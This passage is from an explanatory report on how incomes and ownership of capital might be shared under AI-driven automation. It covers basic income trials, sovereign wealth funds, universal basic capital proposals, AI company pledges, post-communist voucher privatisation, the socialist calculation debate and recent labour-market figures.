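Governments could also provide public services instead of cash. Dynan and colleagues suggest expanding preschool education, care for older people, job training and public transport. They think services open to everyone may attract more support and carry less stigma than benefits for the poor. One advantage of cash is that people can spend it on whatever automation has made cheap, whereas services that still rely on human staff may become relatively expensive. Cash works less well where supply is limited. If everyone in a city gets an extra $500 a month and nobody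 builds more homes, much of the money may go to landlords as higher rent.

Unemployment insurance costs far less than either, because it pays only people who have lost jobs. In the United States it usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a limit. Extending it beyond the usual six months helps people who need longer to retrain, but Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder for work as their benefits run out. Pushing people to search harder does little good when jobs are scarce, and other research they cite supports higher benefits at such times.

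Many people would rather have a job than any of these. Dynan and colleagues describe a survey in which 12,000 Americans imagined a world where robots did nearly all paid work. Two-thirds thought it would be mostly bad. When asked how people should get an income, 39 per cent chose guaranteed public jobs and 31 per cent chose a monthly payment to every adult. In an experiment in a refugee camp, employment improved people's well-being more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

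Korinek and Lockwood are wary of using the personal benefits of work as a reason to limit payments to people who work. People who understand these benefits can choose to work while receiving a basic income. Making payments conditional on work helps only if people underestimate its benefits or if their work also benefits others, for instance by keeping society stable.

### What trials of basic income found

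No country has adopted a permanent universal basic income, so the evidence comes from trials. Four of the best known are in the United States, Kenya, Finland and Germany. The research group OpenResearch ran the American trial, which Sam Altman helped fund, and the charity GiveDirectly pays for the Kenyan one.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month for three years | About 1.3 fewer hours a week; employment 2 percentage points lower |
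| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month for two or twelve years, or about $500 at once | No overall fall; some people left wage work to work for themselves |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in the year to October 2018 |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | €1,200 a month for three years | No clear change; recipients still worked about 40 hours a week |

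These results do not support the fear that people will stop working as soon as they receive free money. The largest negative effect was in the United States, where the researchers compared recipients with 2,000 similar people who got only $50 a month. In the results published in 2024, recipients earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. That is roughly an eighth of what the programme paid them, which they gave up mostly for more free time.

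The Finnish and German results are weaker evidence. In Finland the payment mostly replaced recipients' existing unemployment benefits. The main difference was that they could keep it if they found a job, so the trial was more a test of a better work incentive than of extra income. The government also tightened the rules for other unemployed people in 2018, which makes the second-year results hard to interpret. The German trial had too few recipients to detect a small change in working hours.

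Even a larger trial would differ from a permanent national scheme because its payments end. Someone who receives $1,000 a month for three years gets $36,000 and will need a job again afterwards. A 30-year-old guaranteed the same payment until age 80 would get $600,000 and might never train for a career. The Kenyan trial shows that expecting future payments affects what people do. After about two years, the two-year and twelve-year groups had received similar amounts, but those who expected another ten years of payments had started more businesses.

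The trials also don't test the effects of the taxes that a national scheme would need. Donors or existing public budgets funded all four, so nobody had to work or invest under higher tax rates. In the United States, paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. A thousand recipients spread across two states cannot change rents or wages, whereas a national payment might raise both. The Kenyan trial paid entire villages, so its researchers could study some of these local effects, but the money still came from outside.

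Above all, these trials took place in economies that needed workers. Under full automation, whether people could live well without a job would matter much more than whether a basic income made them work an hour less each week. The closest evidence comes from people who already live without one. Dynan and colleagues cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job felt about the same as before. The researchers' explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to work, which suggests that some of the unhappiness of unemployment comes from living among people who still have jobs.

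## Spreading ownership: public funds and personal capital accounts

A basic income gives people no ownership of the machines, and a later government can cut it. Some economists and politicians therefore want everyone to own part of the capital, either through a public fund or through shares in their own names.

### Degrees of control over capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, order the five main proposals by how much control over capital they give ordinary people. The fourth, universal basic capital (UBC), would give everyone income-producing assets, usually shares, often with limits on selling them.

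| Arrangement | What ordinary people have | What their income depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing of their own | Owners who keep giving |
| Universal basic income | A regular payment, and a vote on taxes | A government that can still tax the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for the government that runs the fund | A government that manages the fund well and keeps paying out |
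| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names | Laws that protect small shareholders |
| UBC with "kill switches" | Machines they can direct, shut down or destroy | Devices that nobody can override |

Ownership partly solves the problem that capital can move abroad. If an American company moves its data centres abroad, the United States may lose tax revenue, but a fund that owns a tenth of the company still receives a tenth of its dividends. A shareholder can also vote on how the company is run.

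The ordering is approximate. Trammell and Ho point out that a state fund voting as one large shareholder might give citizens more influence than millions of small holdings, and that some shares carry no votes.

Workers can stop production today by striking. Under full automation they could no longer do so, but people could still stop production if each of them had a kill switch for some of the machines. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this could be immensely dangerous if done badly, and they include the idea mainly to show how far the principle could go.

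People who want shares could simply buy them with their basic income. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the government might provide capital instead:

- People may save too little or invest badly, because they are used to a world in which they can earn a living by working.
- Widespread ownership protects everyone. If a few people control most of the machines, they may also come to dominate politics, so each person has an interest in other people keeping their shares.
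- Large investors can do things that small ones can't, such as buying into private companies or keeping a close watch on managers.

Poor saving decisions and concentrated power are both reasons to limit people's ability to sell their ownership stakes. The advantages of size are a reason to prefer one public fund to millions of personal accounts.

### Why the right to sell matters

In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital after full automation, so incomes become about as unequal as ownership. A tax on capital that pays for a basic income makes incomes more equal but doesn't change who owns the capital. Universal basic capital (UBC) makes both incomes and ownership more equal because it distributes the capital itself. Growiec and colleagues add, without deriving it, that UBC would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer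 or accumulate their basic holdings.

Suppose one person in a group of ten owns all the capital, worth $1 million. The Gini coefficient for ownership is 0.9, the highest possible in a group of that size. The government then takes half of the capital and divides it equally, so each person receives $50,000 and the original owner ends up with $550,000. The Gini falls to 0.45. If five of the others sell their shares to the original owner and spend the money, the Gini rises to 0.8.

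If people were banned from selling their shares but allowed to use them as collateral for a loan, they could still lose them by failing to repay. A ban on selling also would not stop gaps from reopening as some people reinvested more of their dividends than others.

In the 1990s, the economist John Roemer designed a system that deals with most of this. Every adult would receive coupons that could buy shares but not be exchanged for money. The shares would pay cash dividends and return to the state when the holder died. Growiec and colleagues cite his scheme as a forerunner of today's UBC proposals.

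Another claimed advantage of UBC is that payments rise automatically as the capital stock grows. But they keep pace with it only if the scheme reinvests as large a share of its income as private owners do, or if the government keeps adding to the scheme. Suppose a public scheme and private owners each hold half of all capital, and all of it earns 10 per cent a year. If private owners reinvest everything and the scheme pays out half of its income, the scheme's share of capital falls to about 20 per cent after 30 years. Payments would be more than four times as large as at the start, but private owners would be about seventeen times as rich.

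### Alaska and Norway

Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976. The fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

Unlike the basic income trials, this payment has no end date and reaches a whole population. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The payment is far too small to live on, so it provides little evidence of what people would do if capital income covered their living costs.

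Alaska's fund is the usual example of one that pays people directly, but most of the money withdrawn from it now goes to schools, roads and other public spending. The state can withdraw 5 per cent of the fund's average recent value each year. It withdrew about $3.8 billion for the 2026 budget year, and less than a fifth of that was paid out as dividends.

The dividend is also less secure than the fund. Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't protect the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends, so each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017 because the legislature must approve the payment each year, like any other spending. A sovereign wealth fund can therefore keep assets publicly owned without guaranteeing anyone an income from them.

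Norway uses its oil fund to pay for public services, an arrangement that Trammell and Ho compare to universal basic services. The government made its first deposit in 1996, and by the end of 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $360,000 per inhabitant. The government aims to spend only the expected return after inflation, which is about 3 per cent a year, or nearly $11,000 per person.

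Norwegians cannot sell or borrow against their part of the fund, and every newborn benefits from it automatically. The fund therefore meets Growiec and colleagues' condition without policing what individuals do. It owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, all of them outside Norway, but it does not run the companies it invests in, and its rules generally prevent it from holding more than a tenth of any one company.

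Alaska and Norway already controlled their oil, so they could save the proceeds in their funds without taking anything from existing shareholders. A fund for AI would lack that advantage because AI companies already have owners. A government that wants a large stake in them must buy it, tax it away or persuade the owners to give it up.

### Half of the AI industry

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies and put that stock into a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Companies would pay in shares rather than cash. Sanders released the bill's text on 18 June 2026. Congress has not passed it, and he would have to introduce it again if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

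The threshold for Senator Sanders's proposed one-time 50% equity tax on large AI companies is $200 million in annual revenue, as 杨 reports in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金* (in Chinese). The government would get equal representation on each company's board and could block decisions that harmed the public. This would give it much more power over companies than Norway's fund has.

McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that an independent commission would manage the fund, which would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and initially pay out 5 per cent a year. Split equally among 340 million US residents, that would be about $1,030 each a year, or $147 for every trillion dollars in the fund. Under the bill, the money is also meant for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies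 unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and anything spent on those would not be available for dividends.

A thousand dollars a year would help many families, but it would not replace wages. To pay every resident $1,000 a month at the same rate, the fund would need about $82 trillion, which is more than all listed American companies were worth at the end of 2025.

If AI succeeded and the shares rose tenfold, however, the same fund could pay more than $10,000 a year. This is the best argument for holding shares in AI companies before anyone knows how much work AI will replace, because the shares will be worth most when people most need another income. Korinek and Lockwood describe UBC as a form of insurance for this reason. A fund that bought the shares after prices rose would cost taxpayers much more and offer much less protection.

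The insurance works only if the fund holds the right assets. If the owners of hardware end up with most of the income, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a fund that held shares only in companies developing AI models could do well for a decade and then miss most of the gains from full automation. A fund that also held shares in chipmakers, power companies and robot manufacturers would be safer, as would one that owned part of every large company.

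The fund might also receive no dividends. Fast-growing companies usually reinvest their profits, and Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, has a section titled "There Will Be No Dividends". If the companies paid nothing, the fund would have to sell 5 per cent of its shares each year to make the promised payments. Its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent after ten years, and it would lose its half of the votes in the first year unless the law preserved them. The payments could still rise if share prices rose quickly enough. But the public could live off the shares and keep control of the companies only if the companies paid dividends, which would leave them less to invest.

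Existing shareholders would lose half of what they owned. A levy that happened only once would do little economic damage, because shareholders could not avoid a tax on shares they already had by investing less, but investors might not believe it would happen only once. If a start-up also owed half of its shares when its revenue reached $200 million, its founders would have a strong reason to set it up in another country. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal that would reduce this problem by basing each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so that moving its headquarters would not lower it.

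### Promises from the companies

In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent. Possible uses include large donations to charities and "direct distributions to specific populations". Anthropic gives the effects of AI on workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder approaches.

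The fund has received about 847 million shares, worth $70.3 billion at Anthropic's November public offering price of $83, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus. The first milestone is a share price of $124.50, and each later one is 50 per cent higher than the last. To meet a milestone, the price has to close above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days.

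A tenfold rise in the share price would pass five milestones, at about 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 times the starting price. If the board approved every addition in full and the fund had not sold or given away any shares, the fund would hold up to 15 per cent of Anthropic, or closer to 14 per cent if the company created new shares each time. Anthropic would then be worth roughly $14 trillion and the fund about $2.1 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give everyone in the United States about $310 a year, compared with about $10 from the present holding.

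Nobody outside Anthropic has a right to any of this money. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until the board approves separate rules for running it. Control will then pass to four managers: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, its co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote for the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

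The fund's shares carry no votes while it holds them. They would normally become ordinary voting shares if it sold or gave them to an unrelated party. Anthropic could therefore use the fund to make members of the public shareholders, but it has not said it will. Until it does, the fund belongs at the philanthropic end of Trammell and Ho's ordering, despite holding a great deal of capital.

Anthropic says about 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That figure includes the founders' pledges to donate 80 per cent of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' donations. 日本時事新聞 reports that the founders' pledges are not legally binding and that, according to the prospectus, the founders can withdraw them.

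An older proposal would make such promises binding before the money exists. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that AI companies sign a "windfall clause", committing them to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. In the illustrative version, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

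If world output is $120 trillion, a company with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing. One with profits of $1 trillion would owe about $9 billion, and one with profits of $2 trillion about $171 billion, or about $21 per person on Earth. The clause would cost companies almost nothing today, so they might agree to it. For the same reason, it would do little about inequality until a company grew larger than any in history, and by then it might be hard to force that company to pay.

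OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can change. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26 per cent. That stake may be worth more to the public than the cap, since it has value even if OpenAI never earns its investors a hundredfold return. But the company negotiated the change with its investors and two state attorneys general, and the people the cap was meant to benefit had no vote.

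In an April 2026 policy document, OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it, so a fall in the price of AI software would hurt it less. It could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide together where the money would come from. Until they do, it is impossible to say how large the fund would be or how much it would pay.

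### Accounts for children

The United States already has a small version of personal capital accounts. Under a July 2025 law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into a "Trump account" for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose family claims it. The accounts must hold low-cost funds that track American shares, and children generally cannot withdraw money until the year they turn 18. Families, employers and others can add up to $5,000 a year.

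If shares earn 7 per cent a year, the Treasury's $1,000 will grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. A child whose family also adds $5,000 every year will have about $173,000. Both children will own capital, but one will have about fifty times as much as the other. The accounts may still reduce inequality, because wealthy families would have saved for their children anyway. But the more the accounts encourage private saving, the more they resemble an ordinary tax-favoured investment scheme rather than universal basic capital.

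The starting sum is also very small. Even if AI raised returns to 20 per cent a year, $1,000 would become only about $27,000 after 18 years, and 5 per cent of that is about $1,300 a year. Anyone born before 2025 misses the Treasury's payment, including nearly everyone who might lose a job to AI in the next fifteen years. Anthropic's proposal to make more people eligible would address that exclusion, but fixing the small balances would require much larger deposits, which again raise the question of whom to tax.

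When the owner turns 18, the account becomes subject to much the same rules as a retirement account. Owners can withdraw the money early if they pay tax and, in many cases, a penalty, so a young adult who urgently needs cash can still give up the asset. Completely banning withdrawals would protect the capital better, but it would be harsh on someone with an unpaid medical bill and no wage. A basic income alongside the account would make such a ban less harsh.

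### Vouchers in Russia and the Czech Republic

After the fall of communism, Czechoslovakia and Russia tried to turn almost their entire populations into shareholders at once by giving citizens vouchers for stakes in thousands of state companies.

In Czechoslovakia, any adult citizen could buy a book of vouchers for 1,035 koruna, about a week's wages, and use them to bid for shares. About 8.5 million people took part in the first round in 1992, which covered nearly 1,500 companies. The Czech Republic held a second round after the country split.

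Many people knew little about which companies were worth owning. Investment funds offered to choose for them, and the best-known group, Viktor Kožený's Harvard Capital and Consulting, promised to pay investors at least ten times what their voucher book had cost. Funds collected about 70 per cent of the vouchers in the first round. Control was therefore concentrated in the funds before citizens received any shares, even though citizens could not sell their vouchers for cash.

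Banks that were still largely state-owned ran many of the biggest funds, and often lent to companies their funds partly owned. They had little reason to expose a badly run company if this would also reveal that it could not repay its loans. Some fund and company managers sold assets cheaply to businesses they secretly controlled, which Czechs called "tunnelling". By 1996 several large funds had turned themselves into ordinary companies to escape investment fund rules. Kožený left for the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Czech court convicted him of fraud in his absence.

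Russia began handing out vouchers in October 1992, almost free of charge, to about 144 million people. Each had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and people could sell them immediately. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, which wiped out most people's savings, so many sold their vouchers for cash, often for less than $20. Others gave them to investment funds, some of which disappeared with the money.

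Most Russian companies also chose a form of privatisation that let their managers and workers buy 51 per cent of the voting shares at prices that took little account of inflation. When the programme ended in mid-1994, less than two years after it began, managers and workers held about two-thirds of the shares in a typical privatised company. Workers formally owned much of this, but managers could buy their shares cheaply or pressure them to vote as the managers wanted.

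Vouchers were not the main source of Russia's largest fortunes. In 1995 and 1996 the government borrowed money from a few well-connected banks and let them acquire large stakes in oil and metals companies through rigged auctions. By 2003, according to the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, 22 owners or groups of owners controlled about 40 per cent of sales in the industries they studied. A different voucher scheme could not have prevented this concentration of ownership, because the government sold the most valuable assets outside the voucher program.

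Modern capital accounts would start in better conditions than Russia's vouchers did. A fund that tracks the American stock market holds hundreds of companies that publish audited financial statements, so its owner does not have to guess the value of individual factories, as Russians did. Most Americans also have less urgent need to sell than Russians did during hyperinflation, though this could change if their wages disappeared.

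A ban on selling would have helped Russians who sold their vouchers for a few dollars, but not Czechs whose fund managers were stealing the assets. It might even have hurt the Czechs by preventing them from selling to get out. The more tightly a government restricts sales, the more it needs to protect small shareholders in other ways, such as banning deals between a company and its managers' own businesses. A large public fund can employ people to watch for such deals, which millions of small shareholders have neither the time nor the incentive to do. But citizens, who cannot sell their share of the fund either, then have to watch the fund itself.

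## Replacing markets or private ownership

Public funds and personal accounts change who owns shares, but companies still compete for profit. Some writers think abundance will make that arrangement obsolete, or at least hard to defend. They often conflate ending private ownership of capital with ending the use of prices to decide what gets made and who receives it.

### Visions of life after capitalism

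Aaron Bastani, a British journalist, argues in his 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* that capitalism makes sense only while goods are scarce. Copying a song costs almost nothing, so a company can charge for it only by restricting access. Bastani expects automation, solar power, asteroid mining, gene editing and lab-grown food to bring the cost of producing other goods closer to zero, so that everyone could have luxuries with little work. Reviewers complained that Bastani says little about how such a society would come about.

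The American anarchist Murray Bookchin made a more political argument in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, a 1971 collection of essays. He thought rulers and owners had always used scarcity as an excuse for their power, since somebody had to make people work and decide who went without, and that technology was removing that excuse. Bookchin wanted to abolish both the state and private property, and to have small communities run their own machines and make decisions in face-to-face assemblies.

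In *Beyond capitalism* (2026), the economic historian Aaron Benanav objects that financial returns decide what gets produced, while most people also care about nature, security, good work and democracy. He wants elected boards to control investment, but he would keep markets. His argument does not rely on abundance.

In late 2025, Musk said that people will no longer need money "as a database for labor allocation" (Royle, 2025, *Bad luck, six-figure earners*). By September 2026, he was promising that robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*). He is right that wages steer people into jobs and that full automation would end this use of money. But people also use money to ration goods and compare costs. A castle needs stone, electricity and land, and robots building it can't build a hospital at the same time.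 Musk has said that electricity and mass will still be constraints (Try That in Small Town, *Musk Says Robotics Could End Money’s Traditional Role*).

When an interviewer asked about his trillion-dollar fortune, Musk replied that it was just a percentage of the companies he had built, not money in a bank (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*, 2026). If money disappeared and he kept the companies, he would still control their robots, and anyone who wanted something from them would have to ask him.

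| | Prices guide production | Something else guides production |
|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | Today's market economies | Musk's future without money, if companies keep their owners |
| Public or common ownership | Benanav's plan | Soviet planning; Bookchin's communities |

### Beachfront land when incomes rise tenfold

Imagine a town with 1,000 households and 100 beach houses for rent. Every household would spend up to 30 per cent of its income to live on the beach, so the richest 100 live there. The rent is just above what the 101st-richest household would pay. If that household earns $100,000 a year, the rent is about $30,000 a year.

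Now every income rises tenfold while the prices of ordinary goods stay the same. The next-richest household can offer $300,000, so the rent also rises tenfold and the same 100 households stay on the beach. Everyone can buy ten times as much food and furniture, but the other 900 households still can't afford to live on the beach. If people also spent a larger share of their income on location because they had run out of other things to buy, the rent would rise further.

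Without prices, the town would need another way to decide who gets the houses. A lottery might give a house to someone who prefers the mountains, and if winners could trade their houses for other things, those trades would in effect set prices again. Taking turns would give each household about five weeks a year, which suits holidays but not a permanent home. A committee might favour its friends. If the town kept prices but made incomes equal, the houses would go to the people willing to give up the most for them. Much of what seems unfair about the original outcome therefore comes from unequal incomes, not from prices.

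Land in good places is scarcer than land in general. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Energy has a distant physical limit and a more immediate economic one. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, while the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. At 10 per cent annual growth, energy use would equal all of that sunlight in about 95 years. Long before then, electricity used to build a castle would be unavailable to a data centre. The same is true of copper and other materials, although recycling and new mines can increase the supply.

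Human attention is limited no matter how many films AI can make. If each of 1,000 people wanted the other 999 to listen to them for an hour a day, everyone would have to listen for 999 hours a day. Status, which falls under Keynes's relative needs, is also limited. Political influence is limited too, because giving one person more say over a law leaves everyone else with less.

### The socialist calculation debate

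In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners would not be able to tell whether they were wasting resources. Suppose engineers can build a generator with 10 tons of steel and 2 of copper, or with 4 of steel and 5 of copper. The first design is cheaper only if a ton of copper is worth more than two tons of steel. In a market, engineers can look up the prices, which reflect what other people would pay to use the metals. If the state owns all the steel and copper, nobody trades them, so Mises thought they could not have meaningful prices.

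The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that prices don't require private owners. A planning board could announce a price for each material and tell the managers of state firms to use the cheapest method at those prices. The board would raise the price of copper if managers asked for more than the mines produced, and lower it if copper piled up. This trial and error would eventually balance supply and demand, much as a market does.

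Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, answered in 1945 that the hard part is getting the information in the first place. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises his argument, no single mind has all the knowledge needed to allocate resources sensibly. It is scattered across society in incomplete and often contradictory fragments, many of which soon go out of date. A shipping agent may know that a vessel will leave half empty on Tuesday, but that knowledge is useless by Wednesday. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. In Hayek's example, when a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

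Lange wrote in the 1960s that he could now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell developed this idea into a detailed proposal in the 1990s. Their method starts from a table of what each industry needs from the others:

x = Ax + d

Here x is the total output of each product, A is the table of inputs, and d is what consumers want. Suppose each unit of electricity requires 0.2 units of steel, each unit of steel requires 0.5 units of electricity, and households want 90 units of electricity. The economy must produce 100 units of electricity, which requires 20 units of steel, and making that steel uses the other 10 units of electricity. A real economy has millions of products, but most of them use only a few others directly, so a computer can solve the equations.

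Cockshott and Cottrell measure a product's cost by the labour that goes into it. Under full automation that labour would be zero for every product, so planners would need a different measure. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already found one. When a computer works out the best plan for using limited resources, it can also calculate how much more the plan would achieve with one extra ton of copper, for example. That number serves the same purpose as a price, so even a perfect planner would still use something like prices, though nobody would have to pay them.

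*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with a simulated market in invented economies of 150 industries. The score combined unmet needs, inequality, corruption and other harms, with zero as the best result. In the test economies, the planner scored 0.11 and the market 0.31. Fernández Salguero explains that this does not show that planning works better, because the planner used the table of inputs and the market's firms did not. In addition, about 41 per cent of industries in a typical simulated economy had no firm, and the program assumed that the planner never violated anyone's rights.

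### What more computing power leaves unsolved

Much of Hayek's argument concerns knowledge about production, and AI weakens this part. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can record know-how that used to exist only in people's heads, and can process far more information than human managers can. A café manager in a large chain may know when to expect a rush, which is a reason to let the manager decide how much milk to order. If an AI system can learn this from sales records, head office can order for every café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms and more concentrated industries.

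Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that know-how can also move in the other direction, with AI giving an independent café the marketing and supply-chain expertise of a chain's head office. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about socialism. A chain's head office buys milk at market prices and loses customers if it plans badly, whereas a planner for the whole economy would have neither guide. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* describes enthusiasm for Walmart and Amazon as planned economies, to which the same objection applies.

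Others think AI does little to make central planning viable. *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* argues that it doesn't do so even within a firm. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines wrote, in a passage quoted by DBx (2026), that planning failed because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", not because of a lack of intelligence. This argument is strong while people do the work. Under full automation, however, café managers and shipping agents would be machines, and a planner could in principle read everything they recorded.

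Getting honest information from people would still be difficult. Soviet managers hid spare capacity because a good year would bring them a higher target the next year. AI managers might have no such motive, and sensors could check their reports. But if a planner offered the town's beach houses to whoever wanted them most, all 1,000 households could claim to want one desperately. A price discourages exaggeration because people have to give up something else to pay it. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, audits and penalties made exaggeration unprofitable, but auditors can't measure how much a household wants a beach house.

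People also cannot report wants they do not have yet. A survey in 2020 could not have measured how many people would want to talk to a chatbot every day. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, Evgeny Morozov uses a similar point against other socialists. He argues that people form their views about AI by using it, so no assembly can settle beforehand which values should govern it. He would rather have cities, cooperatives and artists run many different AI projects and learn from what people do with them.

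Computing power also cannot settle what the economy should produce. A computer can find the best plan for a given goal, but someone has to choose the goal, such as whether the next million robots should build hospitals or telescopes. In a market, that choice depends on who has money. If 5 per cent of people received all the income, firms would have no reason to make anything for the rest. The case for prices is therefore much stronger when everyone has a substantial income, whether from a basic income or from shares.

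### Markets without private investors

Benanav's plan would use prices to coordinate everyday production and a political process to decide investment. Each person would receive credits for consumption, including a basic income. Firms would buy supplies from one another with a separate currency called points, which nobody could turn into personal income or save for future investment. Boards of elected workers, consumers and members of the public, along with technical experts, would choose which large projects to fund.

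Benanav defends the boards against Morozov in *A Real Political Economy of Technology* (The Ideas Letter). A school could freely try existing AI tools. But if a new system for the whole district cost 20 to 30 million points, and the education sector had only 100 million to invest that year, someone would have to decide what else to give up. Running many experiments does not avoid this choice, because they compete for the same chips, electricity and skilled staff. Benanav also writes that AI agents "remain undelivered", which is no longer true. But better AI makes his point about scarcity more important, since more projects become worth funding.

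Board members would have less reason to be careful than private investors, because a bad project might at worst lose them an election, not their own money. Firms would also have an incentive to promise large social benefits that are hard to measure. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state firms under socialism spent carelessly because they expected the government to cover their losses, and Benanav's firms might come to expect the same.

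In Elvander and Benanav's *Yes, Let's Talk About the Cookshops of the Future*, Benanav says that Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China successfully combined coordinated investment with markets, though they remained capitalist. South Korea's government could judge success fairly simply, by whether the firms it supported were exporting more. An investment board that valued nature, free time and the quality of care would have no single test like this. Benanav would reply that simple tests are the problem, because they leave out most of what people value.

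### Why not give all capital to one owner?

Trammell and Patel think full automation could make central ownership more efficient than private ownership. If larger investors keep earning higher returns, one enormous fund might earn the highest return. Starting with the same sum, a single fund earning 10 per cent a year would have about 73 per cent more after thirty years than small investors earning 8 per cent. They write that if efficiency were all that mattered, society might as well "go fully communist", with the state owning all capital and sharing the proceeds equally.

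Such a state could still use prices. Trammell and Patel imagine AI entrepreneurs that run competing businesses with state capital, test new products and track only the prices that matter to them. This resembles Lange's socialism, but with far more room for invention. It might also avoid having managers who hide what their factories can produce, if the AI systems reliably did what the state wanted.

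Trammell and Patel would nevertheless keep capital in many hands, because they want power as well as income to be widely shared. If the state owned every machine, everyone's income would depend on whoever controlled the state. This argument supports dispersed ownership but not private ownership in general, since a few private owners could be just as dangerous. In the example above, dispersed ownership leaves small investors with 42 per cent less than the single fund would have given them. They would still have ten times what they started with, so an abundant economy could give up some efficiency for political safety.

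## What jobs, wages and forecasts show so far

The case for taxing machines heavily, or for public ownership of them, is much stronger if people are losing the ability to earn a living from work. Economy-wide unemployment and pay figures show little sign of this so far. But American workers now receive an unusually small share of what businesses produce, and young people seem to be finding it harder to get hired for the kinds of office work AI does best.

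### Unemployment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) on 4 December that the American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Among graduates aged 25 and over, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent, even though graduates do much of the work that AI is best at.

Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank by about a million, even though 123,000 fewer people had jobs. If as many adults had been working or looking for work as a year earlier, and the extra people had found no jobs, the unemployment rate would have been about 5 per cent. But participation has barely changed since January, even though AI improved a great deal in that time, and only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Ageing and low immigration could explain much of the decline in the labour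 force.

Hiring is also weak. U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says the latest three-month average gain of 47,000 jobs is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

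In Britain, unemployment was 5.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to the employers' group CBI (2026), and the number of employees on payrolls had fallen by 121,000 over the year. By the spring of 2026 unemployment was down to 4.9 per cent, and regular pay was 3.4 per cent higher than a year before, according to MoneyWeek's *Is the UK labour market steadying?*

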